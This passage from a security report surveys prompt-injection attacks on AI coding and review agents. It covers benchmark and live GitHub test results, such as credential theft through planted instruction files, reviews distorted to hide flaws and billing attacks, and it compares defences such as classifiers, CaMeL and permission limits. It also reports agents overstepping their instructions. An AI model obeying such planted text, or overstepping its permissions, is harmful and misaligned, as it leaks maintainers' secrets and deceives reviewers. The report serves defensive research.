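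A reviewer that uses the same model as the agent could still catch an attack that the agent would obey. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark for browser agents, found that models can follow injections that they correctly identify when asked to look for them. It also found that even strong detectors flag many harmless pages.

Anthropic's March post gives error rates for both versions of the check. The harmless actions in the test were 10,000 real tool calls by its employees. The dangerous ones were 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions and 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out.

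| Version | Harmless actions blocked | Overstepping missed | Data theft missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick decision only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| With longer reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The longer reasoning removes most false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17 per cent figure comes from only 52 cases, mostly overeager attempts to help, so it does not measure how well the classifier stops injections. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. This is a reason to write precise prompts for unattended workflows, since the classifier could misinterpret "Clean up the pull request" as permission to overwrite its history.

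Later tests included attacks. Anthropic reports that Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions, and that the classifier's miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent after Anthropic strengthened the classifier. Trajectory Labs ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each, and none succeeded against three Claude models with auto mode on. But only 0.09 per cent of attempts succeeded with all permission checks off, so the test could hardly show what the classifier added. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are more informative, because attacks succeeded 19 per cent of the time when it had full access and 5.8 per cent when another model reviewed its actions. The scenarios had been optimised against an older Claude model, so the attacks were not adapted to either company's reviewer.

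Ambiguous requests are harder for auto mode to judge. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a stress test of 128 deliberately unclear scenarios in which auto mode missed 81 per cent of the actions it should have stopped. Many of the missed actions were file edits that the classifier does not check. The 81 per cent figure is not an error rate for everyday use, but edits inside the project folder are what an attacker wants from an agent that repairs code.

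In the experiment with 1,053 testers, auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands, far more than the testers did. That makes it a good replacement for a tired person clicking through prompts, but Anthropic says it should not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. In unattended runs, the harness ends the process after three refusals in a row or 20 in total, because no one is there to approve commands.

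### Rare attacks and false alarms

Even an accurate reviewer raises mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose a project's agents make 10,000 requests in a month, of which 10 are malicious. A classifier that detects 90 per cent of malicious requests and wrongly flags 5 per cent of harmless ones would catch 9 of the 10 attacks, but would also flag about 500 harmless requests. A maintainer who checked every alarm would find one attack for roughly every 57 alarms, and would soon come to expect each alarm to be false.

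A lower false alarm rate helps a great deal. With the error rates of Anthropic's full check (0.4 per cent false alarms and 17 per cent misses), the same month would produce roughly 8 catches and 40 false alarms.

Staged writes help by reducing the number of approval requests. Suppose the 10,000 requests came from 500 runs with 20 tool calls each. If the agent works in a sandbox without secrets or write access, most of those calls need no approval, and only the proposal at the end of each run does. Assume pessimistically that all 10 attacks still end up in a proposal, each in a different run.

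| What the classifier reviews | Requests | Attacks caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every tool call | 10,000 | 9 of 10 | about 500 | about 1 in 57 |
| One proposal per run | 500 | 9 of 10 | about 25 | about 1 in 4 |

A maintainer can now take each alarm seriously, even though the classifier has not improved. At about 17 proposals a day, a team could read all of them, or use a fixed list to handle simple ones such as labels.

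The 90 per cent detection rate is probably too high for code, because a sabotaged patch can look like a normal repair, whereas a command that uploads a key looks wrong by itself. If human reviewers caught malicious patches only as often as the programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study fixed hidden defects, they would stop about 4 of the 10.

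## Tests in simulated and controlled settings

Researchers test controls against prompt injection in simulations because they can't plant thousands of injections in working software projects. They give an agent simulated tools, place injected text where the agent will read it, and count the outcomes. Most published scores for separation and privilege controls come from such tests. The scores vary so widely that a design such as CaMeL can look practical in one test and nearly useless in another.

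### How AgentDojo scores an agent

Many later tests use or extend *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which simulates four workplaces: an office suite, a Slack messaging workspace, a travel agency and a bank. Each consists of data in memory, such as an inbox or an account, and tools that read or change it, so the tests send no real email and move no real money.

A test case in AgentDojo pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal. For example, the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, and the attacker wants a transfer to another account. AgentDojo puts the attacker's instructions somewhere the agent will read during the task. When the agent finishes, ordinary code checks the data to see whether the agent paid the bill and whether it sent the attacker money. AgentDojo does not use a language model as the judge, because text that hijacks the agent could also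 hijack the judge.

Each workplace in AgentDojo pairs every task with every attacker's goal. The office suite has 40 tasks and 6 goals, which make 240 cases. The four workplaces together have 97 tasks and 629 cases. AgentDojo has since grown to more than 900 combinations, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026).

The 2024 tests included a simple privilege control called a tool filter. Before the agent reads any outside text, the model chooses the tools it will need and loses access to the rest. The filter reduced the attack success rate to 7.5 per cent with GPT-4o. It works well when the task only requires reading and the attack requires sending something. But in 17 per cent of the cases, the tools needed for the task were also enough for the attack.

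The automatic scoring makes some mistakes. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that the planted text had sometimes overwritten the details of a bill, so no agent could have paid it. This makes utility under attack look worse than it is. When Costa and colleagues checked by hand the attacks that AgentDojo had scored as successful, they found that their policy had blocked some of them.

A bigger problem is that some test cases are too old to challenge recent models. In *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), a selection of AgentDojo's original cases never succeeded against a recent model, even with no defence. A zero attack success rate on those cases with that model is therefore not evidence that a new defence works.

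### Attacks designed for the defence

Testing a defence against a fixed set of attacks measures only how well it resists those attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) instead adapted their attacks to each of twelve published defences. They used several kinds of automated search and a contest with more than 500 participants. Two of the defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, mainly address jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker.

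| How the defence works | Defences tested | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the wording or layout of the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% |
| Trains the model on known attacks | StruQ, MetaSecAlign, Circuit Breakers | 96% to 100% |
| Screens text with a separate model | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Above 90% for the first three, 71% for PIGuard |
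| Uses a check the attacker is not supposed to know | Data Sentinel, MELON | Data Sentinel failed in every case; MELON 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |

The defences had looked much stronger against fixed attacks. On AgentDojo, these succeeded as little as 1 per cent of the time against spotlighting and sandwiching (which repeats the user's request after the outside text), and 2 per cent against MetaSecAlign. In a selected subset of scenarios, automated search succeeded in 69 per cent, while the human participants between them succeeded in all.

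Every defence in the table depends on how a model interprets the text, so an attacker can keep rewording the text until the model interprets it differently. Rewording does not help against a rule that forbids payments to any account named in outside text, because the rule checks only where the account number came from. The results are therefore much stronger evidence against filters and prompt wording than against enforced limits.

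However, they are not direct evidence that enforced limits work. Nasr and colleagues did not test any such design, although five of them also helped design CaMeL.

### The defenders' reply

The main objection to the study is that its attackers had unrealistic advantages. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, call it a valuable worst-case test, but point out that some attacks required access to the model's weights and a lot of computing power. People also helped write many of the attacks, which makes the results hard to reproduce.

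AutoDojo uses a language model to rewrite the planted text over six rounds, with feedback only on whether each version worked. The resulting attacks succeeded 52.4 per cent of the time against GPT-4o-mini with no defence. PIGuard reduced this to 28.0 per cent and Protect AI's filter to 15.4 per cent. On AgentDojo's fixed attacks, the success rates with these filters were 0.0 and 7.2 per cent, respectively.

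Filters stop many attacks by a weaker opponent, and Nasr and colleagues agree that they are useful against opportunists. But PIGuard and Protect AI's filter also removed harmless text that the agent needed, which cut its success at ordinary tasks by between a quarter and a half on every model.

The stronger attacker is plausible for a public repository, because anyone can read the workflow file, including the prompt and the agent's name, and test an attack on a private copy first. A maintainer who relies on a filter can probably expect results like AutoDojo's against casual attackers and closer to those of Nasr and colleagues against a determined one.

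Ma and colleagues also found that attacks succeed more often when the user's request leaves more open. With GPT-4o-mini and no defence, AgentDojo's fixed attack succeeded in 87.5 per cent of cases where the user told the agent to do whatever some outside text said, and in 63.9 and 43.3 per cent of cases for the two more precise types of request. "Fix the bug described in this issue" leaves much more open than "choose one of these eight labels".

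### Separation and privilege designs on AgentDojo

Progent is a privilege control that checks each tool call against a list of permitted tools and arguments. A model writes the first list from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent gets new information. A logic solver checks whether each change would permit any call the old list blocked. Changes that would do so need approval, and all others take effect immediately.

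*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo with GPT-4o from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent, with little loss of utility. This test approved every broader list automatically to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the first list and every expansion, the rate fell to zero. Only 6 per cent of the changes needed approval, few enough that a reviewer might still read them.

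With its policy checks on, FIDES stopped every attack that Costa and colleagues considered genuine. Such attacks succeeded 152 times against an ordinary GPT-4o agent and 21 times against FIDES with the checks off. Hiding outside text from the planning model therefore prevented most of the successful attacks, and the policy checks stopped the rest. Average utility across the four workplaces fell from 84 per cent for the ordinary agent to 50 per cent for FIDES with its policy on. A better model recovered some of that loss in the travel agency, where replacing GPT-4o with OpenAI's o1 raised utility with the policy on from 41 to 68 per cent.

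CaMeL's results depend even more on its policy. When Garby and colleagues reran it with the policy off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded with MiMo-v2.5. In two other trials, the task was to follow the instructions in a file, and the privileged model wrote a program with a branch for every tool. The file's text could then determine which tools were called, even though the privileged model never saw it. Turning the policy on blocked every attack, but utility collapsed. Garby and colleagues report that a newer design, RANDORI, is nearly as secure and keeps utility at baseline.

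They also looked at the two attacks that succeeded in CaMeL's original evaluation. In one, which is another form of the forged-label problem, the user had asked the agent to make a payment according to a document, and the document named the payee. In the other, the agent quoted a hotel review word for word, which AgentDojo counted as a successful attack. Garby and colleagues found similar leftover cases in other systems and see them as a general limit of information-flow tracking.

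AutoDojo tested several of these designs with adaptive attacks. CaMeL was the most effective of the ten defences tested, but it lost the most utility on four of the five models. Progent let through 7.7 per cent of attacks with GPT-4o-mini. DRIFT, which checks calls against a plan and also uses a model to delete suspicious instructions, let through 6.4 per cent, up from 2.6 per cent under fixed attacks. Ma and colleagues attribute such increases to defences still relying on a model's judgement while the agent runs.

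ROPE, another 2026 design, permits a sensitive argument only if its value traces back to the user. Attacks on it succeeded at most 11 per cent of the time in any category of task, and it reduced utility by at most 7 points. This is the best balance of security and utility in the study, although four of AutoDojo's six authors also designed ROPE.

*Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) reports that no adaptive attacks on AgentDojo succeeded against its system, CoDA. But the researchers gave CoDA an ideal policy for each task, which is more realistic for a workflow that repeats one job than for a personal assistant.

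### Attacks that stay within the task

Most AgentDojo attacks try to make the agent do something unrelated to its task, which tool restrictions are best at preventing. In *Beyond Instruction Override*, Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026) tested attacks that change how the agent does its assigned task. In one case, a buyer claims that the rules allow a larger refund than the order record shows. The agent still issues a refund, as it should, but for the wrong amount.

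One of the three environments closely matches this report's subject. The agent is a maintainer's assistant in an open-source repository, and the attackers are outside contributors. Maintainers' decisions, test results and permission levels outrank anything a contributor writes. A contributor's false statement that the maintainers had already approved a change would count as an attack, even if it contained no instruction.

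Across all three environments and five models, these attacks succeeded 17.0 per cent of the time with no defence and 15.4 per cent with Progent. Progent had little to block because the agent was using the right tool and only the value was wrong. In a closer analysis of two models, Progent and DRIFT blocked less than 10 per cent of the tampered calls that the agents attempted. DRIFT's deletion step was more effective. On its own, it cut the success rate of attacks that stated a goal to 2.4 per cent, but attacks that misstated the current facts still succeeded 12.1 per cent of the time.

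CaMeL held the rate of successful attacks to 1.3 per cent. Zhang and colleagues wrote policies that accepted amounts, recipients and similar values only from trusted fields, which is the right rule for this kind of attack. With these policies, however, the agent completed only 13.3 per cent of its ordinary tasks, compared with 95.3 per cent without a defence. An agent that completes so few tasks also gives attackers fewer chances, so the low attack rate probably overstates how well CaMeL distinguishes good values from bad.

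### Which scores are comparable

The table lists the main results. Where it gives two figures, the first is for the agent without the design and the second is for the agent with it.

| Test | Model | Design | Attack success | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues: AgentDojo, fixed attacks | GPT-4o | Progent | 39.9% → 1.0% | Little change |
| Costa and colleagues: AgentDojo, fixed attacks | GPT-4o | FIDES | 152 successes → 0 | 84% → 50% |
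| Ma and colleagues: AgentDojo, adaptive attacks | GPT-4o-mini | Progent | 52.4% → 7.7% | Down by at most 7 points |
| Same test | GPT-4o-mini | DRIFT | 52.4% → 6.4% | Down by 18 points |
| Zhang and colleagues: attacks within the task | Average of five | CaMeL | 17.0% → 1.3% | 95.3% → 13.3% |
| Same test | Average of five | Progent | 17.0% → 15.4% | 95.3% → 74.9% |
| Same test | Average of five | DRIFT | 17.0% → 7.0% | 95.3% → 88.9% |
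| *The Devil is in the Context*: newly written cases | A recent model | CaMeL | 17.5% → 2.5% | 27.5% with CaMeL |

Only rows from the same test are directly comparable. Progent scored 1.0, 7.7 and 15.4 per cent in three different tests. The attacks became adaptive in the second test and no longer needed a forbidden tool in the third, so the higher scores do not mean that Progent got worse. The percentages in the last row move in steps of 2.5 points, which suggests only about 40 cases, so there may have been only six fewer successful attacks with CaMeL than with no defence.

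The same name can also refer to different software. *MetaPI* (2026), another benchmark, ran CaMeL with a default policy that allows every tool call, so any protection came from separating the plan from the data. *INFUSE* adapted CaMeL and Progent to agents that work through a shell, as coding agents do. Neither adaptation reduced attacks by a statistically significant amount, and Progent cut utility by 64 to 75 per cent on three of the four models with utility results. *INFUSE* limits these findings to its own adaptations, but they suggest that scores from tests with narrow tools such as "send email" may not carry over to an agent that can run any command.

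In tests of agents that operate a computer through its screen, *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* found that a CaMeL-based design added 1.88 times the tokens used by an undefended agent. A FIDES-based design added 29.6 times the undefended agent's tokens because it sent the planning model the full history at every step.

### A public competition against 13 models

The tests so far measure what a control adds to a model, whereas a competition run by the security company Gray Swan AI measured how well models resist on their own. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 succeeded. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and did not reveal it in its final answer.

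Every model was vulnerable to at least some attacks. The attack success rate was 0.5 per cent against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, 1.0 per cent against Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3 per cent against Haiku 4.5. OpenAI's GPT-5 models were also among the more resistant. The rate was 4.8 per cent against Moonshot's Kimi K2 and highest, at 8.5 per cent, against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Attacks on coding agents succeeded 2.51 per cent of the time, compared with 4.82 per cent for agents with other tools. The 15 coding scenarios included reviews of pull requests in copies of real open-source projects. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that coding agents resisted attacks more often because the scenarios used genuine coding transcripts, which may resemble the models' safety training.

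The participants had advantages over a stranger on GitHub because they could see the conversation and knew which action to aim for. But the rates include every failed draft, so they understate what a practised attacker can do with a finished attack. Attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios. The 44 attacks in the researchers' collection that had succeeded against it worked on the other models 44 to 81 per cent of the time.

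All 13 models are now old, and resistance can change quickly. When successful attacks from the competition were replayed, they worked 45 per cent of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro but 16 per cent against Gemini 3 Pro. The auto mode tests described earlier covered newer models from two other companies. Without permission checks, attacks succeeded 0.09 per cent of the time against three Claude models and 19 per cent against GPT-5.6 Sol. Those tests used different attacks from the competition's, so the figures do not form a trend.

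### Coding editors in 2025

An earlier test of coding tools found much higher attack success rates. *Your AI, My Shell* (Liu et al., 2025) tested Cursor and GitHub Copilot, two code editors with built-in agents, using 314 injections placed in outside material such as instruction files. Up to 84 per cent of the attacks made the editor run unauthorised commands.

Models have become more resistant since then, and vendors now offer sandboxes for several coding agents, including Copilot, so the 84 per cent figure is not a suitable estimate for current products. The models' greater resistance probably helps less against attacks in instruction files, because the harness loads those files as trusted. Liu and colleagues also found that limits on running commands did not fully solve the problem, because an attacker could put the harmful command into the project's code instead.

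### Why a low success rate does not limit the damage

If models resist almost every injection, the value of separate jobs and proxies depends on how many attempts an attacker can make and how much a single success is worth.

Suppose an attack succeeds with probability p, and each attempt is independent of the others. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At the 0.5 per cent attack success rate for Claude Opus 4.5, 200 attempts give a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. At 0.09 per cent, 1,000 attempts give a 59 per cent chance. Real attempts are not fully independent, because a model that refuses a text once will often refuse it again. But in the competition, successes against each model grew roughly in proportion to attempts, and participants showed no sign of running out of ideas.

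A maintainer would notice 200 strange issues in one project, but an attacker could open one issue in each of 200 projects that use the same agent and workflow. A single stolen publishing key might let the attacker reach thousands of users. Because the attacker needs only one attempt to succeed, an average success rate does not fully capture the risk.

The rebuilt labelling workflow, by contrast, would limit the damage to a wrong label and some wasted money even if every injection succeeded.

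Making models better at refusing injected instructions is still valuable, especially where the agent needs some freedom. Permission settings can't stop an agent whose job is to review patches from approving a bad one, and tests by Zhang and colleagues show that tool restrictions do little about a false value in a permitted call. In those cases, the model's own judgement is a large part of the defence. Relying on that judgement is reasonable for a label that a maintainer can correct in seconds, but not for a credential that can publish the project's packages. Dziemian and colleagues, who include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, also conclude that training models to resist injection is not enough and call for architectural defences.

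### What a simulator leaves out

Simulated tests are useful for comparing designs because they are easy to repeat. Zhang and colleagues ran 1,433 attacks on each of 40 combinations of model and defence, more than 57,000 runs in total. On GitHub, each run would have needed a runner and a repository in a known state.

The drawback of testing at this scale is that the tools are imitations. *AgentDyn* (2026), a successor to AgentDojo, includes more realistic GitHub tasks that require the agent to plan as it goes. But its agent acts on a sandboxed imitation of GitHub, without a repository token whose real permissions limit what it can do. The sandbox also lacks a runner with a credential left on its disk by the checkout step, and a firewall between the job and the internet.

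Simulated tools can make an agent seem more or less vulnerable than it would be in a real workflow. If a hijacked agent calls an imitation tool that merges a pull request, the simulator records a successful attack, even though GitHub would reject the merge in a real workflow with a read-only token. Another agent might pass every simulated test because none of its imitation tools can reach a secret, but then find one in a configuration file on the real runner.

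## Tests on live pipelines

GitInject, a testing framework by Isbarov and colleagues, attacks agents in real GitHub workflows with the same tokens, sandboxes and permissions a project would have. The researchers published it in June 2026 and later revised it. Its tests are small, but they directly measure how much individual workflow settings help.

### How GitInject runs an attack

Each run starts with a new public repository. GitInject adds the workflow file, some source code and any secrets the workflow needs, then puts the planted text in a pull request or issue. GitHub starts the workflow as it would for any other project. When the workflow finishes, GitInject uses GitHub's API to check what happened, such as whether a token appeared in a public comment, and then deletes the repository.

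Because the score comes from the repository's state, planted text cannot cause a successful attack to be scored as a failure. This method works for stolen credentials but not for verdict manipulation, where the attack succeeds if the review leaves out a flaw. For those attacks, Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the reviews, and the researchers checked every judgement by hand. The manual check matters because some of these attacks succeeded when the same model was the reviewer.

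The main tests covered five workflows from four providers.

| Workflow | Started by | Token left on disk after checkout | Agent's tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude review | `pull_request` | Yes | Viewing and commenting on pull requests |
| Claude issue triage | New issue | Yes | Unrestricted |
| Codex review | `pull_request` | Yes | Codex's default sandbox |
| Gemini assistant | `pull_request_target` | No | A few commands for reading and searching files |
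| Cline assistant | Issue comment | Yes | Unrestricted |

Four of these are the vendors' published examples, unchanged. Google's example uses `pull_request`, but the researchers switched it to `pull_request_target` so that pull requests from forks would have access to the model key. Google documents this option with a security warning.

### Eleven attacks and their results

Six of the eleven attacks use an instruction file. For each of Claude, Codex and Gemini, one file attack steals a credential and another makes the reviewer overlook a security flaw. The other five attacks use the text of a pull request or issue. Two of them try to steal a credential, and the rest try to distort a review, list the owner's private repositories or run up the model bill.

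Isbarov and colleagues tried each attack on every workflow it could apply to. Of the 23 combinations, 15 succeeded with at least one model, and every provider's agent was vulnerable to at least one attack.

| Attacker's aim | Succeeded | Attempted |
|---|---|---|
| Steal a credential | 5 | 10 |
| Distort a review | 5 | 6 |
| List private repositories | 1 | 3 |
| Run up the bill | 4 | 4 |

The attack on private repositories worked only against the Cline assistant running GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model. Anyone could start that workflow by mentioning the agent in a comment, and the agent had a credential that let it read the owner's private repositories. Removing either condition would have stopped the attack. Every attempt to steal a credential through an issue's text failed.

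The billing attack succeeded in all four workflows where the researchers tried it, including one that used Claude Opus 4.7. An extremely long pull request cost the owner $1.11 when the agent did the extra work. Refusing reduced the cost to $0.32 but could not eliminate it, because the agent still had to read the text. At those prices, 100 such pull requests would cost $32 to $111, unless GitHub slowed the attacker down first.

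### The same instruction in a description and in a file

For each of nine models, the researchers compared instructions in a pull request's description with equivalent ones in an instruction file. The table shows which attacks worked. The researchers ran each test five times and got the same result every time.

| Model | Theft, description | Theft, file | Distorted review, description | Distorted review, file |
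|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | No | No | No | No |
| GPT-4o-mini | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5 | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| GPT-5.4 | No | No | No | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | No | Yes | No | Yes |

The file attack worked in 14 of these 18 comparisons. In 10 of those 14, the equivalent instruction had failed in the description. No instruction worked in the description but failed in the file. Only Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted both file attacks.

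The difference did not depend on exact wording. The researchers had another model write ten paraphrases of each attack for each entry point and tried them on Claude Sonnet 4.5. All 20 worked in the file, but none worked in the description. When the researchers ran the review without the planted file, Claude reported the security flaw, so the file had caused Claude not to report it.

Much of this results from the vendors' designs, in which the harness presents these files as the owner's guidance. Anthropic's action, for example, includes an instruction for the model to "always read and follow" CLAUDE.md.

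The evidence is mixed on whether newer models are better at spotting a malicious file. The newest Claude and GPT models in the test resisted the attacks, but the newest Gemini model did not. Isbarov and colleagues consider two attacks per model too few to show a trend.

Placement also mattered in laboratory tests. In *Where You Inject Matters*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) put identical text in different parts of a coding project and counted only runs in which the agent read it. GPT-5.4 followed the text 2.6 times as often in a README or to-do file as in a code or data file. For one request, to make a covert list of the project's files, the rate was 86 per cent in the README and 19 per cent in code files. GPT-5.4 had resisted both of GitInject's file attacks, so a model that passes those two tests may still follow text planted in project files.

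*CARI* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found an even larger difference. GPT-5.4-mini followed the same instructions 8.9 per cent of the time in an ordinary file, 35.6 per cent in a log, and 93.3 per cent in an error message that followed the agent's own action. The attacker in that test controlled a running service, which a stranger on GitHub usually does not. However, an agent that repairs failed builds reads test output, and whoever wrote the pull request may be able to influence that output.

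### GitLab and Hugging Face

The file attacks also worked outside GitHub, on the code-hosting service GitLab and on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Isbarov and colleagues wrote workflows for both in which Claude Code reviewed a contribution that included the attacker's CLAUDE.md.

Hugging Face gave a different result from the other two platforms for one entry point, so platform details can still change the outcome. This part of the study was also much smaller, with one agent and two attacks. It did not test GitLab Duo, GitLab's own AI product, or self-hosted runners.

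### What each control stopped

The researchers then added controls to the workflows and repeated nine of the attacks, leaving out the two that arrive through issues because these controls apply to pull requests. To measure utility, they used five ordinary review tasks, such as finding a vulnerability, confirming that a fix works and noticing outdated documentation. They ran every attack and task five times with each control.

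| Control | Attacks still succeeding, out of 9 | Ordinary tasks completed, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 5 |
| Checkout credentials not stored | 6 | 5 |
| Agent's tools restricted | 5 | 4 |
| Markdown files stripped | 3 | 4 |
| Author filter | 0 | 4 |
| Advisory-only permissions | 9 | 4 |
| Credentials not stored, tools restricted and Markdown stripped | 2 | 4 |
| Those three plus the author filter | 0 | 3 |

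The nine attacks are four credential thefts, four distorted reviews and one billing attack. From this breakdown, readers can infer which attacks probably survived each control.

**Not storing checkout credentials** stops the three thefts that depend on the token left on the runner's disk. It does not protect the Gemini workflow, which already had this setting, because the attacker's file led the agent to the model provider's key, which the harness still held in memory. The setting takes one line and did not reduce utility, so every project that doesn't need the stored token should use it.

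**Restricting tools** removes the shell commands that all four thefts relied on. It does not stop the distorted reviews or the billing attack, because an agent can write a bad review or a very long answer without a shell. Among these nine attacks, tool restriction stops every one that the checkout setting stops. Using both is still worthwhile, because the tests covered particular commands and cannot rule out other ways to reach a credential.

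Stripping Markdown files before the agent starts blocks all six instruction-file attacks but not the three in the pull request's description. It also hides legitimate documentation from the reviewer, which would make outdated documentation hard to notice.

**Advisory-only permissions** let the agent comment on a pull request but not merge it. All nine attacks still succeed because none of them needs a merge. This result understates the control's value. A person can still reject the pull request after a misleading review, whereas an agent with merge permission could merge the flaw itself.

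An author filter stops all nine attacks because every one came from an outsider. That result follows from how the researchers chose the attacks and does not show that the filter makes the agent any safer once it runs. Four ordinary tasks still succeeded, so those pull requests must have come from accounts the filter admits. A project that wants an agent to review strangers' contributions would lose much more than one task in five.

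With the first three controls combined, only two attacks should still work: the distorted review and the billing attack that use the description. A limit on the length of text sent to the model would reduce the cost of each billing attack but would also reject some large, legitimate pull requests.

### Instruction files from the main branch

The harness could load instruction files only from the project's main branch, as described earlier. This is less crude than stripping every Markdown file, because the agent could still read the documentation in a pull request.

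Anthropic has already done something similar for other configuration files. *CVE 2026 47751*, an entry in OSV's public database of software flaws, describes a weakness in Claude Code Action that let a pull request's configuration file run code on the runner. Version 1.0.74 fixed it by restoring the `.claude/` folder and the `.mcp.json` file from the pull request's base branch before the agent starts.

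The harness needs a list of the files to restore, and that list keeps growing. Gemini CLI can load custom commands from TOML files, and Claude Code Action supports custom tools written in Python and TypeScript. Isbarov and colleagues did not test these as injection routes, but a filter for Markdown files would miss them. The vendor is better placed than each project to keep the list complete, because the vendor decides what the harness loads.

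Projects might not lose much by ignoring instruction files when they review outsiders' work. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) reports that 90.6 per cent of repositories configured for agent tools include such files. But it also cites an experiment by Gloaguen and colleagues in which the files did not significantly improve agents' success at coding tasks and raised the cost of running the model by more than 20 per cent.

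### Why distorted reviews are hardest to stop

Maintainers can guard against credential theft by taking away an agent's credentials or shell commands, but this does not prevent an attacker from distorting a review. That attack needs only the text of the pull request and permission to post a comment, both of which a reviewing agent needs to do its job.

Blocking pull requests that change only CLAUDE.md does not help, because the attacker can add an ordinary code change to the same pull request. Maintainers could leave the description out of the prompt, which would stop the surviving attack in its present form. But the agent would still have to read the code, and the attacker could put the injected instructions in code comments instead.

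The remaining controls are author filters and human review, which have the weaknesses described earlier. Isbarov and colleagues reach much the same conclusion and recommend human review or advisory-only permissions for projects that accept outside contributions.

### What three simulators missed

Isbarov and colleagues also tested whether simulators could have predicted such results. They wrote ten attacks and ran them in three simulators: AgentDojo, InjecAgent and ToolEmu. Six of the ten depend on conditions found on a real runner, such as the token on its disk. Two look workable but fail on GitHub because the sandbox or network rules block them. The last two are controls that a simulator can represent accurately.

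The researchers combined these attacks with five models and two tasks, calling each combination a channel. They could compare 69 channels across all three simulators and GitHub. On GitHub, 14 of the 69 succeeded. AgentDojo missed 10 of those 14, and the other two simulators missed all 14.

The simulator misses attacks because of the gaps described earlier. When a hijacked agent looks for a token, the simulated shell returns nothing, so the simulator records the attack as failed.

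Simulators also make the opposite mistake when they lack a limit that GitHub enforces. In one attack that a language model suggested, planted text in a failed test's output made a repair agent move a release label onto unreviewed code. The attack worked in all five live runs from the repository owner's account. When the researchers tried it from an outsider's fork, GitHub did not supply the details that the workflow checks before it starts the agent, so the agent never ran. A simulator without that rule would have reported a serious vulnerability that outsiders could exploit.

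The researchers deliberately chose six attacks that rely on things the simulators lack, so the 71.4 per cent figure is not AgentDojo's general error rate. They also acknowledge that AgentDojo was not designed to imitate a GitHub runner. A simulator with a dummy token on its disk would probably catch some of the six attacks.

The figure also rests on only 14 successes, so the 95 per cent interval for AgentDojo's miss rate runs from about 45 to 88 per cent. Even 45 per cent would be too high for a maintainer who wants to know whether a workflow is safe. The first version of the study reported a nearly identical miss rate, 71.2 per cent, but from 80 live successes in 100 channels. The revised version has 55 live failures, up from 20 in the first, so the researchers must have changed how they classified some outcomes as well as dropping channels.

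Simulation is still useful for developing attacks. GitInject can reconstruct the prompt and query the model directly in under five seconds, while a live run takes one to two minutes. The researchers used simulation to find promising attacks and then confirmed them on GitHub.

### How much five runs can show

Five failures in a row do not prove that an attack never works. Isbarov and colleagues use the Wilson interval, a standard way to estimate a range for the true success rate from a small number of trials. The 95 per cent interval includes every rate p for which the observed rate is within 1.96 standard errors of p. With no successes in n runs, that means:

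p ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Squaring both sides and solving for p gives the upper limit:

p ≤ 1.96² / (n + 1.96²)

For five runs, this is 3.84 / 8.84, or 43.4 per cent. By the same method, five successes in five runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 56.6 per cent.

A less extreme example, which may be more relevant to maintainers, is an attack that works one time in ten. It would fail five times in a row 59 per cent of the time. The researchers would have needed about 380 runs without a successful attack to bring the upper limit down to 1 per cent.

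The results as a whole are more convincing than any single "No" in the table of models. Isbarov and colleagues list 54 combinations of attack, workflow and model, and in each one the attack succeeded in all five runs or in none. If many of the true success rates were near the middle, some combinations would have given mixed results. The 31 combinations in which the attack failed add up to 155 runs without a success, so it is unlikely that most of those attacks work even 5 per cent of the time, though one or two might.

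The choice of attacks also limits the results, and more runs would not fix that. The researchers tested the controls against nine attacks they had selected, and they describe the scores as coverage of those nine, not as rates for attacks in general. Unlike Nasr and colleagues in their study of defences, they did not redesign the attacks for each control. This matters least for the checkout setting, since rewording an attack cannot recover a token that is not on the disk. It matters more for tool restriction, where an attacker could look for a permitted tool that does the same job as a forbidden one.

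### Which projects the results apply to

The Claude and Codex reviewers ran on the `pull_request` trigger, which normally withholds the model key from forks, so a stranger's pull request would usually fail to start the agent in a project that used these workflows unchanged. Even if the project supplied the key some other way, a stolen repository token would be read-only and of little use in a public repository.

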